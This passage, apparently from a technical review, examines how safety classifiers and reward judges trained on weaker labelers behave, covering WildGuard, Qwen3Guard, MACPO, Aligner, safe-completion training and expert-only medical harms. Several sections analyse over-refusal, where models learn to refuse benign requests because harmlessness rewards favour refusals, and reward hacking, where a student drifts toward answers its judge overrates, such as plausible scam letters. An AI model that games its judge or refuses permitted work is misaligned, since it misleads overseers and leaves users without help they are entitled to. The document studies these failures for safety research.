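| HarmAug | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.4B | WildGuard's data and 100,000 generated instructions | None of its own | Not reported |
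| Qwen3Guard | Vote of Qwen models with up to 235B | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | 1.19 million items | Some human labels, and a small set to guide the vote | 85.6–88.9 (8B) |
| Constitutional classifiers | Claude models following written rules | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Writing the rules | Not reported |

ShieldGemma and WildGuard each outscored the other on the test that matched its own policy, so ShieldGemma's low score doesn't mean that human labels are worse. On ShieldGemma's own test prompts, ShieldGemma 9B scored 82.8 and WildGuard 77.9. ShieldGemma's training targeted four types of harm, while WildGuard's policy also covers subjects such as privacy and misinformation.

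Sharma and colleagues report that a chatbot with Anthropic's classifiers refused over 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers also increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The 2026 version flags 0.05% of traffic.

In AEGIS2.0, labels from three language models corrected an error caused by how the human annotation was designed. Annotators had labeled entire conversations, so a polite refusal of a dangerous request could be labeled "unsafe". When Ghosh and colleagues replaced the model labels with these conversation labels, F1 on WildGuard's test responses fell from 75.3 to 51.1.

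WildGuard's license ruled out using it directly, but the developers of AegisGuard chose the three models that labeled AegisGuard's training data partly because their verdicts correlated with WildGuard's. WildGuard had learned mainly from GPT-4, so a consistent mistake by GPT-4 could have influenced AegisGuard, even though GPT-4 labeled none of its data.

### Classifiers that beat their labelers

WildGuard sometimes did better than GPT-4 on the human-labeled test:

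| F1 | GPT-4 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in plain prompts | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Harm in disguised prompts | 81.6 | 85.5 |
| Harm in all prompts | 87.9 | 88.9 |
| Harm in responses | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| Whether a response is a refusal | 92.4 | 88.6 |

WildGuard's one-point lead over GPT-4 on all prompts could easily be due to chance in a test of about 1,700 items. Its lead on disguised prompts is more convincing, but WildGuard had trained on prompts from the same pipeline, while GPT-4 had only instructions. The pipeline made each disguised prompt by rewriting a plain one, whose harmfulness is easier to judge. The training labels may have kept some of that information, although GPT-4's verdicts could change them.

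A small part of WildGuard's training data comes closer to weak-to-strong training. OpenAI's Moderation API labeled 1,888 prompts from real chats, though it scored only 25.4 on ToxicChat, a human-labeled benchmark of real user prompts. WildGuard scored 70.8 there, and 10.3 points less when Rao and colleagues trained it without these prompts. WildGuard therefore benefited from the labels of a much weaker classifier. However, it also learned about harm from the other 98% of its data, and the 1,888 prompts may mostly have helped it learn what real requests look like.

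The HarmAug classifier also beat its teacher on average, with an F1 of 73.6 against 70.8, despite being about 18 times smaller. But it had a second source of labels, because its training data included WildGuard's training set. Its scores look much more like WildGuard's than like those of its official teacher:

| Benchmark | Llama Guard 3 | HarmAug | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 80.6 | 72.4 | 72.7 |
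| ToxicChat | 48.6 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| HarmBench | 85.5 | 83.3 | 86.0 |
| WildGuard's test set | 68.5 | 75.8 | 75.0 |

HarmAug's average score is 1.6 points from WildGuard's and 8.0 points from Llama Guard 3's. HarmAug and WildGuard may make different mistakes despite their similar scores, but the simplest explanation for HarmAug's lead is that it learned from better labels rather than correcting its teacher's. Even without the generated instructions, HarmAug averaged 72.7.

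### Where classifiers and people disagree

Estimates of how well WildGuard's labels match human judgment vary widely. In the original audit of 500 items, GPT-4 agreed with a majority of annotators on 92% of labels for prompts, 82% for responses and 95% for refusals. When annotators for *Paved with True Intents* (2026) relabeled prompts from the dataset, they kept 72.5% of the labels, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. Different annotators and instructions may explain part of the gap, since people often disagree about harm.

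Annotators changed the label from safe to harmful on 18.7% of disguised prompts and 7.0% of plain ones. If the annotators are right, the original labels are too permissive, especially on disguised requests, and a classifier could learn this pattern.

Much of the disagreement between classifiers comes from their policies. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which users can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Switching the 8-billion-parameter version from strict to loose mode raised its score on the OpenAI Moderation benchmark from 68.8 to 81.3, but lowered its score on the older Aegis benchmark from 91.4 to 76.0.

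Qwen3Guard's headline result, an average of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks, uses the better mode for each benchmark. A user who doesn't know which policy a benchmark follows can't make that choice. With one mode throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of the best earlier classifier in the comparison.

Disagreement was widest on political topics. On the Qwen team's set of politically sensitive Chinese prompts, WildGuard scored 17.8 and Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, scored 88.6. Qwen's policy has a category for false information about governments and public figures, so the gap probably reflects different rules about what to prohibit more than a difference in ability.

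Some classifiers share weaknesses. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several classifiers on the rules of the social network X, divided into 23 risk categories. Average recall ranged from 0.03 for the smallest ShieldGemma to 0.86 for WildGuard. Yet WildGuard, ShieldGemma 9B, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail and a fourth classifier all had their lowest recall in the same category, between 0 and 0.52. Its examples may be difficult or badly labeled, but either way, adding a second classifier would probably help least in that category.

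Deriving classifiers from the same model can make such overlaps more likely. *ThinkGuard* (2025) finds that Aegis Guard, a predecessor of AegisGuard, behaves much like Llama Guard, the model NVIDIA built it from.

### Whether several labelers help

The Qwen team had only Qwen models vote on labels. The resulting labels matched human labels with an F1 above 90, but the team gives no score for a single labeler, so it's unclear how much the voting contributed. Voting also can't remove mistakes that most of the models share. The team then trained models on half of the data and used them to correct labels in the other half. This raised average scores by 0.5 to 1.1 points, as you would expect if it mostly removed random errors.

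Combining different kinds of classifier seems more promising. Cunningham and colleagues paired a fine-tuned language model, which reads the text of the conversation, with a linear probe on the protected chatbot's internal activations. The two appeared to pick up complementary signals, and the combination could be more robust than either alone. This result only concerns combining classifiers, and no one seems to have tested whether probes would make better labelers.

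Developers can also use split votes to find items that need human labeling. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three safety experts labeled the items on which the initial votes had split evenly among harmful, potentially harmful and safe. After practicing together on 50 examples, the experts agreed substantially.

### Circular test sets

If the same labeler labels both the training and test sets, a classifier scores higher by copying the labeler's mistakes than by correcting them, as with any learnable mistake in gold labels. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) evaluates classifiers partly on 2,300 model-written texts. Three language models labeled them, and the researchers kept only items on which at least two confirmed the intended label. They call the result a "gold standard", but the filter removes the cases on which models tend to be wrong or uncertain. The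 paper also uses *BeaverTails*, which has human labels.

Circularity can be less obvious when a dataset mixes human and model labels. On the AEGIS2.0 test responses, WildGuard beat Llama Guard 3 by 83.5 to 65.7, but many of those labels came from three models that Ghosh and colleagues chose for their similarity to WildGuard. On the responses in WildGuard's own test set, which people labeled, its lead was smaller, at 75.4 to 70.0. The two tests contain different texts, so the choice of labelers may explain only part of the difference between the two leads.

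The same problem arises when one classifier is used both to select training data and to grade the result. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot on refusals filtered with WildGuard, then used WildGuard to measure how often the chatbot refused. A phrase that WildGuard misclassified as a refusal could therefore enter the training data and later be counted as a refusal in the evaluation. They scored harmfulness with Llama Guard 3, so that measure avoids this particular problem.

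The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard to help train a chatbot, so it graded the chatbot with two other models, WildGuard and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Qwen judge wasn't fully independent, because a closely related Qwen model had helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. The two judges also disagreed, rating 98.1% and 86.5% of one trained chatbot's answers safe.

Human labels can test a classifier independently of the model that labeled its training data, if people judge the items without seeing the model's labels. For WildGuard's test set, three annotators labeled each of 1,725 pairs of prompts and responses, and the majority label was used. Rao and colleagues then inspected the items on which GPT-4 disagreed with the majority. This second check slightly favors GPT-4, because nobody reexamined mistakes that it shared with the annotators. WildGuard's lead over GPT-4 on disguised prompts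 is a little more credible because the check favored GPT-4.

People can check every label in a test set of moderate size. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' actions, two reviewers examined each item and a third resolved disagreements. They corrected 165 detailed labels, such as the type of harm, but only a few safe/unsafe verdicts. Human review doesn't add kinds of requests that the model never wrote, so a test also needs prompts from real users.

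### Classifiers that read the policy

A classifier trained on fixed labels has one policy built into its parameters. Suppose a developer decides to allow questions about picking locks, and this affects 2% of WildGuard's 86,759 training items. About 1,700 labels would then be wrong in the same way, and a classifier trained on them would keep blocking these questions. The developer would have to relabel the items and retrain the classifier.

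Relabeling is now practical on a large scale. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) used GPT-5 Mini to relabel about 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets, identifying personal information under 12 written policies. The researchers revised the policies when they noticed recurring mistakes. Because the same model relabeled all 77 datasets, any mistakes they missed have a single source.

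The alternative is to give the classifier the policy along with each request, so that a developer can edit the policy without retraining. Including a policy in the prompt isn't enough to make a classifier customizable. ShieldGemma's prompt includes the definition of one harm, but *TRACE* (2026) lists ShieldGemma among the classifiers that don't support custom categories. A model that always sees the same definitions in training can learn to ignore them.

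Training on ordinary safety labels transfers poorly to new rules. In an experiment for *DynaGuard* (2025), such training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's F1 from 41.0 to 79.6 on WildGuard's test, but only from 26.7 to 33.3 on a test of rules that the model hadn't seen. *SingGuard* (2026) therefore trains on the same content under different policies and recomputes the label each time, so the classifier has to use the policy to get the answer right. Ghosh and colleagues used a simpler method. They added dialogues in which a chatbot must stay on permitted topics to the training data, which raised F1 on four new categories by 1.5 to 7.3 points.

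Reading a complicated policy takes time, which is a problem for a classifier that screens every message. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to compress its reasoning into ten internal steps instead of writing it out. The model reached 84.5% average accuracy and ran about 11 times faster than a Qwen3 model of the same size that reasons in text.

A classifier that reads a policy can still learn its labeler's mistakes. If the labeler takes "harassment" to include harsh restaurant reviews, the classifier may learn that reading and apply it to every policy that uses the word. Specifying what is allowed as well as what is prohibited may help. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) lists legitimate contexts, such as journalism and victim support, alongside each harm before generating any data. The developer also needs new test labels whenever the policy changes, because a classifier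 that follows the new policy perfectly will lose points on a test labeled under the old one.

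## From judging harm to deciding how to answer

A safety classifier only has to label a request, but a chatbot has to write a reply, and the label "harmful" doesn't specify what that reply should be. Suppose someone asks how thieves get past a car's electronic lock. A chatbot could decline in one sentence, decline and suggest ways to protect a car, describe the common methods in general terms, or give working instructions. The first three may all be acceptable, but some would help a worried car owner much more than others.

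A student could therefore correct all of its labeler's mistakes in judging harm and still answer badly. Conversely, if a student wrongly judges a chemistry question to be dangerous, the mistake does little damage as long as the student explains the chemistry and leaves out only the quantities.

### Answers that the judge has never seen

A classifier usually trains on weak labels collected before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the student keeps generating new answers during training, and a judge, usually a reward model, scores them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the student moves toward answers the judge overrates, which may look nothing like the ones the judge was trained on.

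Even a rare mistake by the judge can then matter. Suppose 2% of a student's answers to requests for scam letters are polite, plausible scams, and the judge scores these above all the others. If the judge is right about the remaining answers, it is 98% accurate. But if the student writes 50 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the student has a 64% chance of keeping a scam (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times, which can make a rare answer the usual one.

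The student can also learn to refuse everything, because harmlessness scores don't penalize needless refusals. A weak judge may even rate them higher than informative answers, since refusals resemble each other, while an informative answer may contain something the judge can't evaluate.

Suppose a weak judge gives refusals an average score of 0.98 but gives good answers to benign questions only 0.90, because it has learned that a tenth of similar-looking answers are harmful. If half of all requests are benign, a chatbot that answers those and refuses the rest averages 0.94. A chatbot that refuses everything averages 0.98, so training favors refusing everything. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only reward models similarly favored refusals.

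### Labelers that choose between two answers

One way to limit this problem is to have the labelers compare existing answers instead of scoring the student's own writing. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* did this with small Qwen2.5 reward models, which picked the less harmful of two answers in Anthropic's dataset. The student then trained on these choices with DPO.

The paper's own method, RAVEN, uses three labelers and learns how much weight to give each of them:

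1. The student first trains only on pairs on which all three labelers agree, and the labelers have equal weight.
2. It then trains on all pairs. Each step updates both the student and the labelers' weights, and labelers whose predictions fit the student's better gain weight.
3. The labelers' combined confidence sets how strongly training raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

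If the labelers give the chosen answer a probability of 0.9, the two strengths are 0.9 and 0.1. The student therefore learns from confident labels mostly what to write and very little about what to avoid, which seems an odd choice when the rejected answer is clearly dangerous.

RAVEN raised the student's win rate from 61.5% to 63.6% and its PGR from 0.23 to 0.53, compared with plain training on one labeler's choices. Giving the three labelers equal weight throughout didn't help (61.4%). When the labelers had learned from helpfulness pairs instead, RAVEN raised the win rate from 61.4% to 64.0%. These gains of 2 to 3 points are only modest evidence, because each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.5 points.

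For each comparison, GPT-4o received a request and two answers in random order, wrote one sentence comparing them, and picked the more harmless answer. It wasn't asked to judge helpfulness, so a student could have raised its win rate simply by refusing more often.

It's also not entirely clear what the PGR measures. The paper describes win rate as a comparison between a model's answers after DPO and its answers before. If the labeler and the student were each compared with their own earlier version, their win rates measure improvement from different starting points, and the two could have the same win rate even if one wrote much more harmful answers.

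### Labelers that write answers

In *MACPO*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024) had the weak models write answers for the student to learn from. The three weak models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the student was Llama 2 70B. All four were base models without chat training.

The method needs a good and a bad version of every model. Each labeler trains on the preferred answers from half of the data, and a copy of it trains on the rejected answers. A good and a bad labeler then answer the questions in the other half, and two copies of the student learn from those answers. After that, the models go through three rounds of training:

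1. The three good labelers answer each question. The student keeps the answer with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one that it finds most predictable.
2. The bad student answers the same question.
3. The good student trains with DPO to prefer the labeler's good answer to the bad student's answer. An additional loss term keeps the good answer probable.
4. The good student writes new answers. Each labeler trains to prefer these to the answers of its own bad copy.

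Lyu and colleagues reason that a model learns more from good answers it wouldn't have written itself, and that training repeatedly on its own good answers can make it worse. They want the bad answers to come from the model itself, since these show the mistakes it's likely to make.

A reward model scored the answers on a scale from 0 to 100. HH-Helpful and HH-Harmless are the two parts of Anthropic's preference data.

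| Training | HH-Helpful | HH-Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on weak answers | 38.30 | 58.49 | 51.44 |
| Confidence loss | 37.09 | 59.29 | 50.83 |
| MACPO, round 1 | 58.06 | 59.20 | 61.16 |
| MACPO, round 2 | 69.08 | 69.55 | 63.43 |
| MACPO, round 3 | 69.81 | 70.25 | 63.49 |

Helpfulness rose by almost 20 points in the first round. Harmlessness barely changed in that round, ending just below the score for the confidence loss, and then rose by 10 points in the second. The original confidence loss works only for classification, so Lyu and colleagues approximated it by mixing the labelers' answers with the student's own in one training set.

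The helpfulness score of 69.81 and the harmlessness score of 70.25 come from different students, each trained on one kind of data and tested on prompts of the same kind. The scores therefore don't show whether the harmlessness student refuses many ordinary questions or whether the helpfulness student complies with dangerous ones. The PKU-SafeRLHF result comes closer to combining the two goals, because the team kept only pairs whose preferred answer was also safe.

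The reward model is also a weak point. It has 6.9 billion parameters, about as many as the labelers and a tenth as many as the student. On HH-Harmless, it gave all the competing methods scores between 56 and 59, so it may not be very sensitive to differences in harmlessness.

Comparisons by GPT-4o and by people support the ranking, though each used only 100 prompts per dataset. These are MACPO's results on HH-Harmless:

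| Opponent | Judge | MACPO won | Tied | MACPO lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | GPT-4o | 76 | 14 | 10 |
| Confidence loss | GPT-4o | 80 | 13 | 7 |
| Confidence loss | People | 69 | 17 | 14 |
| RLCD | People | 50 | 27 | 23 |

On HH-Helpful, people preferred MACPO to the confidence loss by 91 to 3. MACPO's lead over RLCD was much smaller. RLCD has the untrained student write one answer under a prompt that encourages good behavior and another under a prompt that encourages bad behavior, then trains the student to prefer the first.

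The human judges were told that a harmless model should refuse to engage in harmful behavior and give safe, neutral responses, so an evasive answer could rate well. In one printed example, the students were asked for the cruelest thing one could say to someone. The student with plain training produced an insult. The MACPO student did better than evade the question. It described the damage that such language does and encouraged kindness, a reply that a safe/unsafe label couldn't have taught it to write.

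When Lyu and colleagues chose among the labelers' three answers at random instead of taking the most predictable one, the final score fell by 7.8 points on HH-Harmless but only 1.9 on HH-Helpful. The student's existing knowledge may lead it to assign low probability to a labeler's mistakes, in which case choosing the most predictable answer removes them. But stock refusals are also very predictable, so this method could instead be selecting more of them. Counting refusals on harmless questions would help distinguish these explanations.

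There is no ceiling model, so we can't calculate a PGR. MACPO also used more gold data than plain training, since the bad labelers learned from rejected answers that plain training doesn't use. And its labelers improved in every round, so by the end the student learned from better supervisors than at the start. This may be a good way to train a chatbot, but it's less informative about what a student can do with supervision that stays weak.

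### Labelers that correct answers

A weak model may be able to improve an existing answer even when it can't write a good one from scratch. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small models only to revise answers. An Aligner reads a question and an answer and writes a corrected version, or copies the answer if it needs no changes. The training data paired answers from several open models with revisions by GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and human annotators.

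The corrections can go directly to the user. With the 7-billion-parameter Aligner, GPT-4's answers improved by 26.9% in harmlessness and 17.5% in helpfulness. These percentages are the share of comparisons the corrected answer won minus the share it lost, so 60% could mean 70 wins, 20 ties and 10 losses out of 100. Llama 2 70B Chat was already cautious and gained only 2–4% in harmlessness.

The corrections can also be used to train a larger model, the student. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the student learns to write the corrected answer. In DPO and *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), it learns from the preference for the corrected answer over the original. The table compares each trained student with the same model before this training.

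| Student | Aligner | Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 7B | SFT | +14.0% | +63.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | 7B | RLHF | −38.9% | +62.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | 7B | DPO | −51.3% | +57.1% |
| Alpaca2-13B | 7B | SFT | +28.4% | +59.6% |
| Alpaca2-13B | 7B | RLHF | +21.6% | +43.9% |
| Alpaca2-13B | 7B | DPO | −9.6% | +68.4% |
| Alpaca2-70B | 13B | SFT | +8.2% | +61.6% |

All seven students became more harmless, but three of the four trained with RLHF or DPO became less helpful. Ji and colleagues attribute this to conservative answers with little information, and note that safety can be improved "through simple rejection". The SFT students improved on both measures, perhaps because they had complete answers to imitate. A preference label only marks which of two answers is better, and training toward the better one can overshoot the corrected answer and produce a refusal.

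However, the drop in helpfulness may not be entirely bad. The two test sets, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, consist mostly or entirely of risky requests, and GPT-4 was instructed to disregard safety when judging helpfulness, so a justified refusal would count as less helpful than a dangerous answer. To find out whether the students refused too much, Ji and colleagues would have needed a test with harmless requests.

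The experiment also differs from the usual weak-to-strong design. Alpaca-7B is the same size as its Aligner, so only the 13- and 70-billion-parameter students are larger than their Aligners. All the students trained on corrected answers from Alpaca-7B instead of corrections to their own answers, so the experiment does not show whether a small model can usefully correct a 70-billion-parameter model's answers. An Aligner trained on GPT-4's revisions may also be better at correcting answers than its size suggests.

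### Grading the content of the answer

OpenAI changed what the judge evaluates. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that teaching a model when to refuse puts too much weight on how a request is worded. In their example, a user asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered in full when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused when the same request was worded slightly more suspiciously.

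*Safe-completion training* rewards a model for being as helpful as it can without writing anything that violates the safety policy. The model first imitates examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without operational details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer with

r = h · s

where s is safety and h is helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. A serious violation has an s of 0, and a minor one falls somewhere in between. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's interests in another way, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting something safer.

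The table uses invented numbers to show how this reward could work for the question about car locks. The lax judge gives working instructions a safety score of 0.8 because it misses what makes them dangerous. The strict judge gives the general explanation only 0.5 because it marks down technical content. Their other scores match the accurate judge's.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Reward, accurate judge | Reward, lax judge | Reward, strict judge |
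|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions | 1.0 | 0 | **0.80** | 0 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | **0.60** | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.40** |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With an accurate judge, the general explanation gets the highest reward. If the reward were s alone, it would only tie with the two refusals. Multiplying by helpfulness therefore removes the advantage of always giving a flat refusal, even with the strict judge. But the lax judge's mistake leads the student to write working instructions, and the strict judge's mistake leads it to refuse a question it could have partly answered.

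### The controlled comparison

Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. One learned when to refuse, and the other received safe-completion training. For the human evaluation, they randomly selected 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behavior. Three to five people judged each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
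|---|---|---|
| Share of answers judged safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The share of clearly unsafe answers fell by a third. The team also had a reasoning model grade answers to about 9,000 prompts, including some about sexual content, hate and private data. Safety improved on *dual-use* prompts, which could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and stayed about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among the malicious prompts, it declined slightly on requests for help with illicit behavior. The team thinks these additional failures were probably less severe.

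On malicious prompts, the helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of this increase is expected because safe-completion training rewards adding safety advice and useful alternatives, and the scale does too. A flat refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2 and useful alternatives score 3. The human comparison is more convincing because the reviewers used their own idea of helpfulness.

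On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models were about equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. OpenAI also used the method for GPT-5. People judged GPT-5 safer and more helpful than o3, but those models differ in much more than their safety training.

### A weak judge of content

To label a request, a judge only has to decide whether the request sounds dangerous. To grade an answer by OpenAI's method, it has to estimate how much the answer would help someone do harm. Under the policy, the judge checks whether the answer gives procedural guidance, solves problems that come up along the way, reveals sensitive data or supplies ideas. It also has to distinguish minor violations from serious ones and recognize a useful alternative. A labeler that knows no virology could flag every question about viruses, but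 it couldn't reliably tell a general explanation from one that gives someone the step they were missing.

Even capable models seem to find answers harder to judge than requests, as GPT-4 did in the WildGuard audit.

Grading answers is easier in one respect, because the judge doesn't have to guess the user's intent. Both versions of the pyrotechnics question would lead to the same circuit details, and a judge that recognized those details as dangerous would score both answers low. A weak judge might therefore do better with answers on subjects it understands and worse on others.

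The safety judge's mistakes distort the reward most for the most helpful answers, because the formula multiplies any error in s by h. Overrating safety by 0.8 adds 0.8 to the reward for working instructions with a helpfulness of 1, but only 0.08 for an answer with a helpfulness of 0.1. The most helpful answers also often contain the most technical detail, which is where a weak judge is most likely to be wrong.

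Yuan and colleagues didn't test a weak judge. An experiment could use the same small model to label requests for one student's refusal training and to grade another student's answers during training. More capable judges could then count dangerous details and needless refusals in both students' replies. Repeating the count during training would be important, because a student may need time to find the answers that its judge overrates.

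## Harms that only experts recognize

A parent asks a chatbot how to care for a two-month-old with a fever, and it recommends plenty to drink, light clothing and rest. The answer doesn't mention that a baby under three months old with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) uses this omission as an example of what physicians should look for when they grade chatbots. Most lay labelers would see nothing wrong with such an answer, because every sentence in it can be reasonable. Code with a subtle security flaw is similar, because it runs correctly and looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the flaw.

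These *expert-only harms* are probably the hardest test for weak supervision. The labeler's mistakes are systematic and always consist of judging harmful content harmless. They also tend to be dangerous, because errors often injure people in subjects that take years to learn, such as prescribing drugs.

A PGR computed over all answers can hide a student's failure to recognize expert-only harms. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers have such harms. Lay labelers miss all 30 and make 70 random mistakes on the rest, so they are 90% accurate. The student corrects 60 of the random mistakes but still misses all 30 harms, so it reaches 96%. A ceiling model that corrects the same 60 mistakes and also catches 20 of the harms reaches 98%. The PGR is 0.75, although the student recovered none of the ceiling model's improvement on expert-only harms.

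### Two concepts that fit the same labels

A student trained on lay labels could learn the concept "harmful" and apply it to cases that it understands better than the labeler does. It could also learn the narrower concept "looks harmful to a layperson". The two concepts agree on most answers:

| Child with a fever | Answer | Layperson's label | Expert's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months old | Ignore the fever, whatever happens | Harmful | Harmful |
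| Two months old | Plenty to drink, light clothing and rest | Safe | Harmful |
| Eight years old | Plenty to drink, light clothing and rest | Safe | Safe |

If the training data contain no answers like the one in the second row, the labels fit both concepts equally well, and which one the student learns depends on its prior knowledge. Either result is plausible. Medical text in the pretraining data connects harm with what happens to patients, which favors the broader concept. But the pretraining data also include much text by laypeople, and the student is good at predicting what they would say, which favors the other concept.

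Real training data would contain such answers, and each one labeled "safe" is evidence for the narrower concept. A developer who doesn't know which answers these are can't remove them one by one, but could leave out whole subjects, such as medication, and train only on harms that laypeople judge well. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) takes this general approach, training models on tasks that people can supervise and testing them on harder ones.

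If the student passes the second answer, it may not know about fever in young babies. Asking it directly would help to check this. If the student says that a feverish two-month-old needs emergency care but still labels the answer "safe", it has either learned the narrower concept or failed to apply what it knows. Yang and colleagues also singled out cases that the strong model knows and the labeler doesn't, but they inferred this knowledge from a separate model with gold labels.

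### How far laypeople and physicians differ

The clearest figures come from medicine. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had four physicians rate GPT-3's answers to 150 questions from a telemedicine site, and the ratings put 44% of the answers in a low-accuracy group. The team also showed 96 members of the public ten questions each, with unlabeled answers from doctors or GPT-3. Participants rated their trust in the answers and their willingness to follow the advice on a scale from 1 to 5.

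| Source of the answer | Called valid | Trust | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

As labelers, these participants would have passed 87% of the low-accuracy answers and rejected 5% of the high-accuracy ones. Their balanced accuracy would be 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

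This probably overstates the gap in judging harm. An answer could be classed as low-accuracy because most physicians rated its accuracy "maybe", and an inaccurate answer isn't always dangerous. The physicians also seem to have known that a model wrote the answers. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated GPT-3's answers well below the doctors' answers, while physicians who didn't know it rated the two about the same. Some of the low accuracy ratings may reflect prejudice against AI. But current models make fewer crude mistakes than GPT-3, so the harms that remain may be harder for a layperson to spot.

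Laypeople's confidence may not indicate which of their harm judgments are wrong. In another of Shekar and colleagues' experiments, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Judging harm is a different task, but if confidence is equally uninformative there, soft labels based on it would give the student little information about which judgments to doubt.

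In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from three newer models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5) to 30 patient questions from an online forum. The physicians rated the models clearly differently on accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians found more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand. A labeler who prefers clear answers could therefore teach a student model to leave out warnings.

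The laypeople in this study rated how trustworthy, understandable and actionable the answers were. They didn't rate harm, so the study can't show how many harmful answers they would have accepted. The group was also small and young, with an average age of about 25.

These figures may not apply to other subjects. A working attack can sometimes prove that a flaw in code is real, so security experts may disagree less than physicians do.

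### Models as judges of expert-only harm

A model labeler may miss medical harms even though it knows more medicine than most laypeople. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether language models could tell which answers to patients left out safety-critical information. The models' AUC was between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Even with the models' help, clinicians would have had to review more than 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, which is no better than choosing answers at random.

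This is also a problem for the student. If it can't recognize a dangerous omission, training it on lay labels can't draw out that knowledge. However, the models in that test acted as judges without special training, and a model trained on clinicians' labels might do much better.

Models don't necessarily err in the same direction as laypeople. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared a model judge with clinicians on simulated conversations about suicide risk. When they disagreed, the model most often rated the potential for harm as high where the clinicians rated the same content as best practice. A student trained on this judge's labels might learn to avoid helpful conversations, so replacing lay labelers with a model could lead to over-refusal instead of permissiveness.

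### How reliable the expert labels are

Experts also disagree with each other, which matters more here than in most experiments. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether answers met written criteria. The judgments came from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical answers. Pairs of physicians disagreed in about 22% of cases. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking criteria at random at that rate would disagree 35% of the time.

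If physicians err independently, agreement of 78% implies that each is wrong about 13% of the time. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers have expert-only harms and laypeople judge the other 950 correctly. One physician with this error rate would rightly contradict the laypeople on about 44 of the 50, but wrongly contradict them on about 124 of the 950. Most of the apparent cases of superior expertise would be expert mistakes:

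| Experts per answer (majority vote) | Share of lay–expert differences that are expert mistakes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 26% |

A student would lose points for correctly disagreeing with those mistaken labels. The true figures for clear dangers are probably better than the table shows, because Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agree on plainly good or bad answers and disagree on borderline ones. But if experts share a mistake, the true figures would be worse than the table shows.

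Better questions would also help a little. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a question lacked context or had ambiguous wording. In the fever example, a question that doesn't give the child's age has no single correct label. Genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference to the odds of disagreement.

Other disagreements come from the experts' principles. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes differences among mental health experts to different clinical philosophies, which averaging can't resolve. An experiment should report such items separately, because a student model that agrees with one school of thought hasn't corrected for gaps in its supervisor's knowledge.

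Judging some answers takes more than one kind of expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses *complementary labels*, in which a specialist rules out one possible answer without knowing the right one. It combines many of these with a few ordinary labels to estimate a model's accuracy. When the question is whether an answer is harmful, one pharmacologist can establish that it is by finding a dangerous drug interaction, but finding none rules out only harms in pharmacology.

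### Sandwiching

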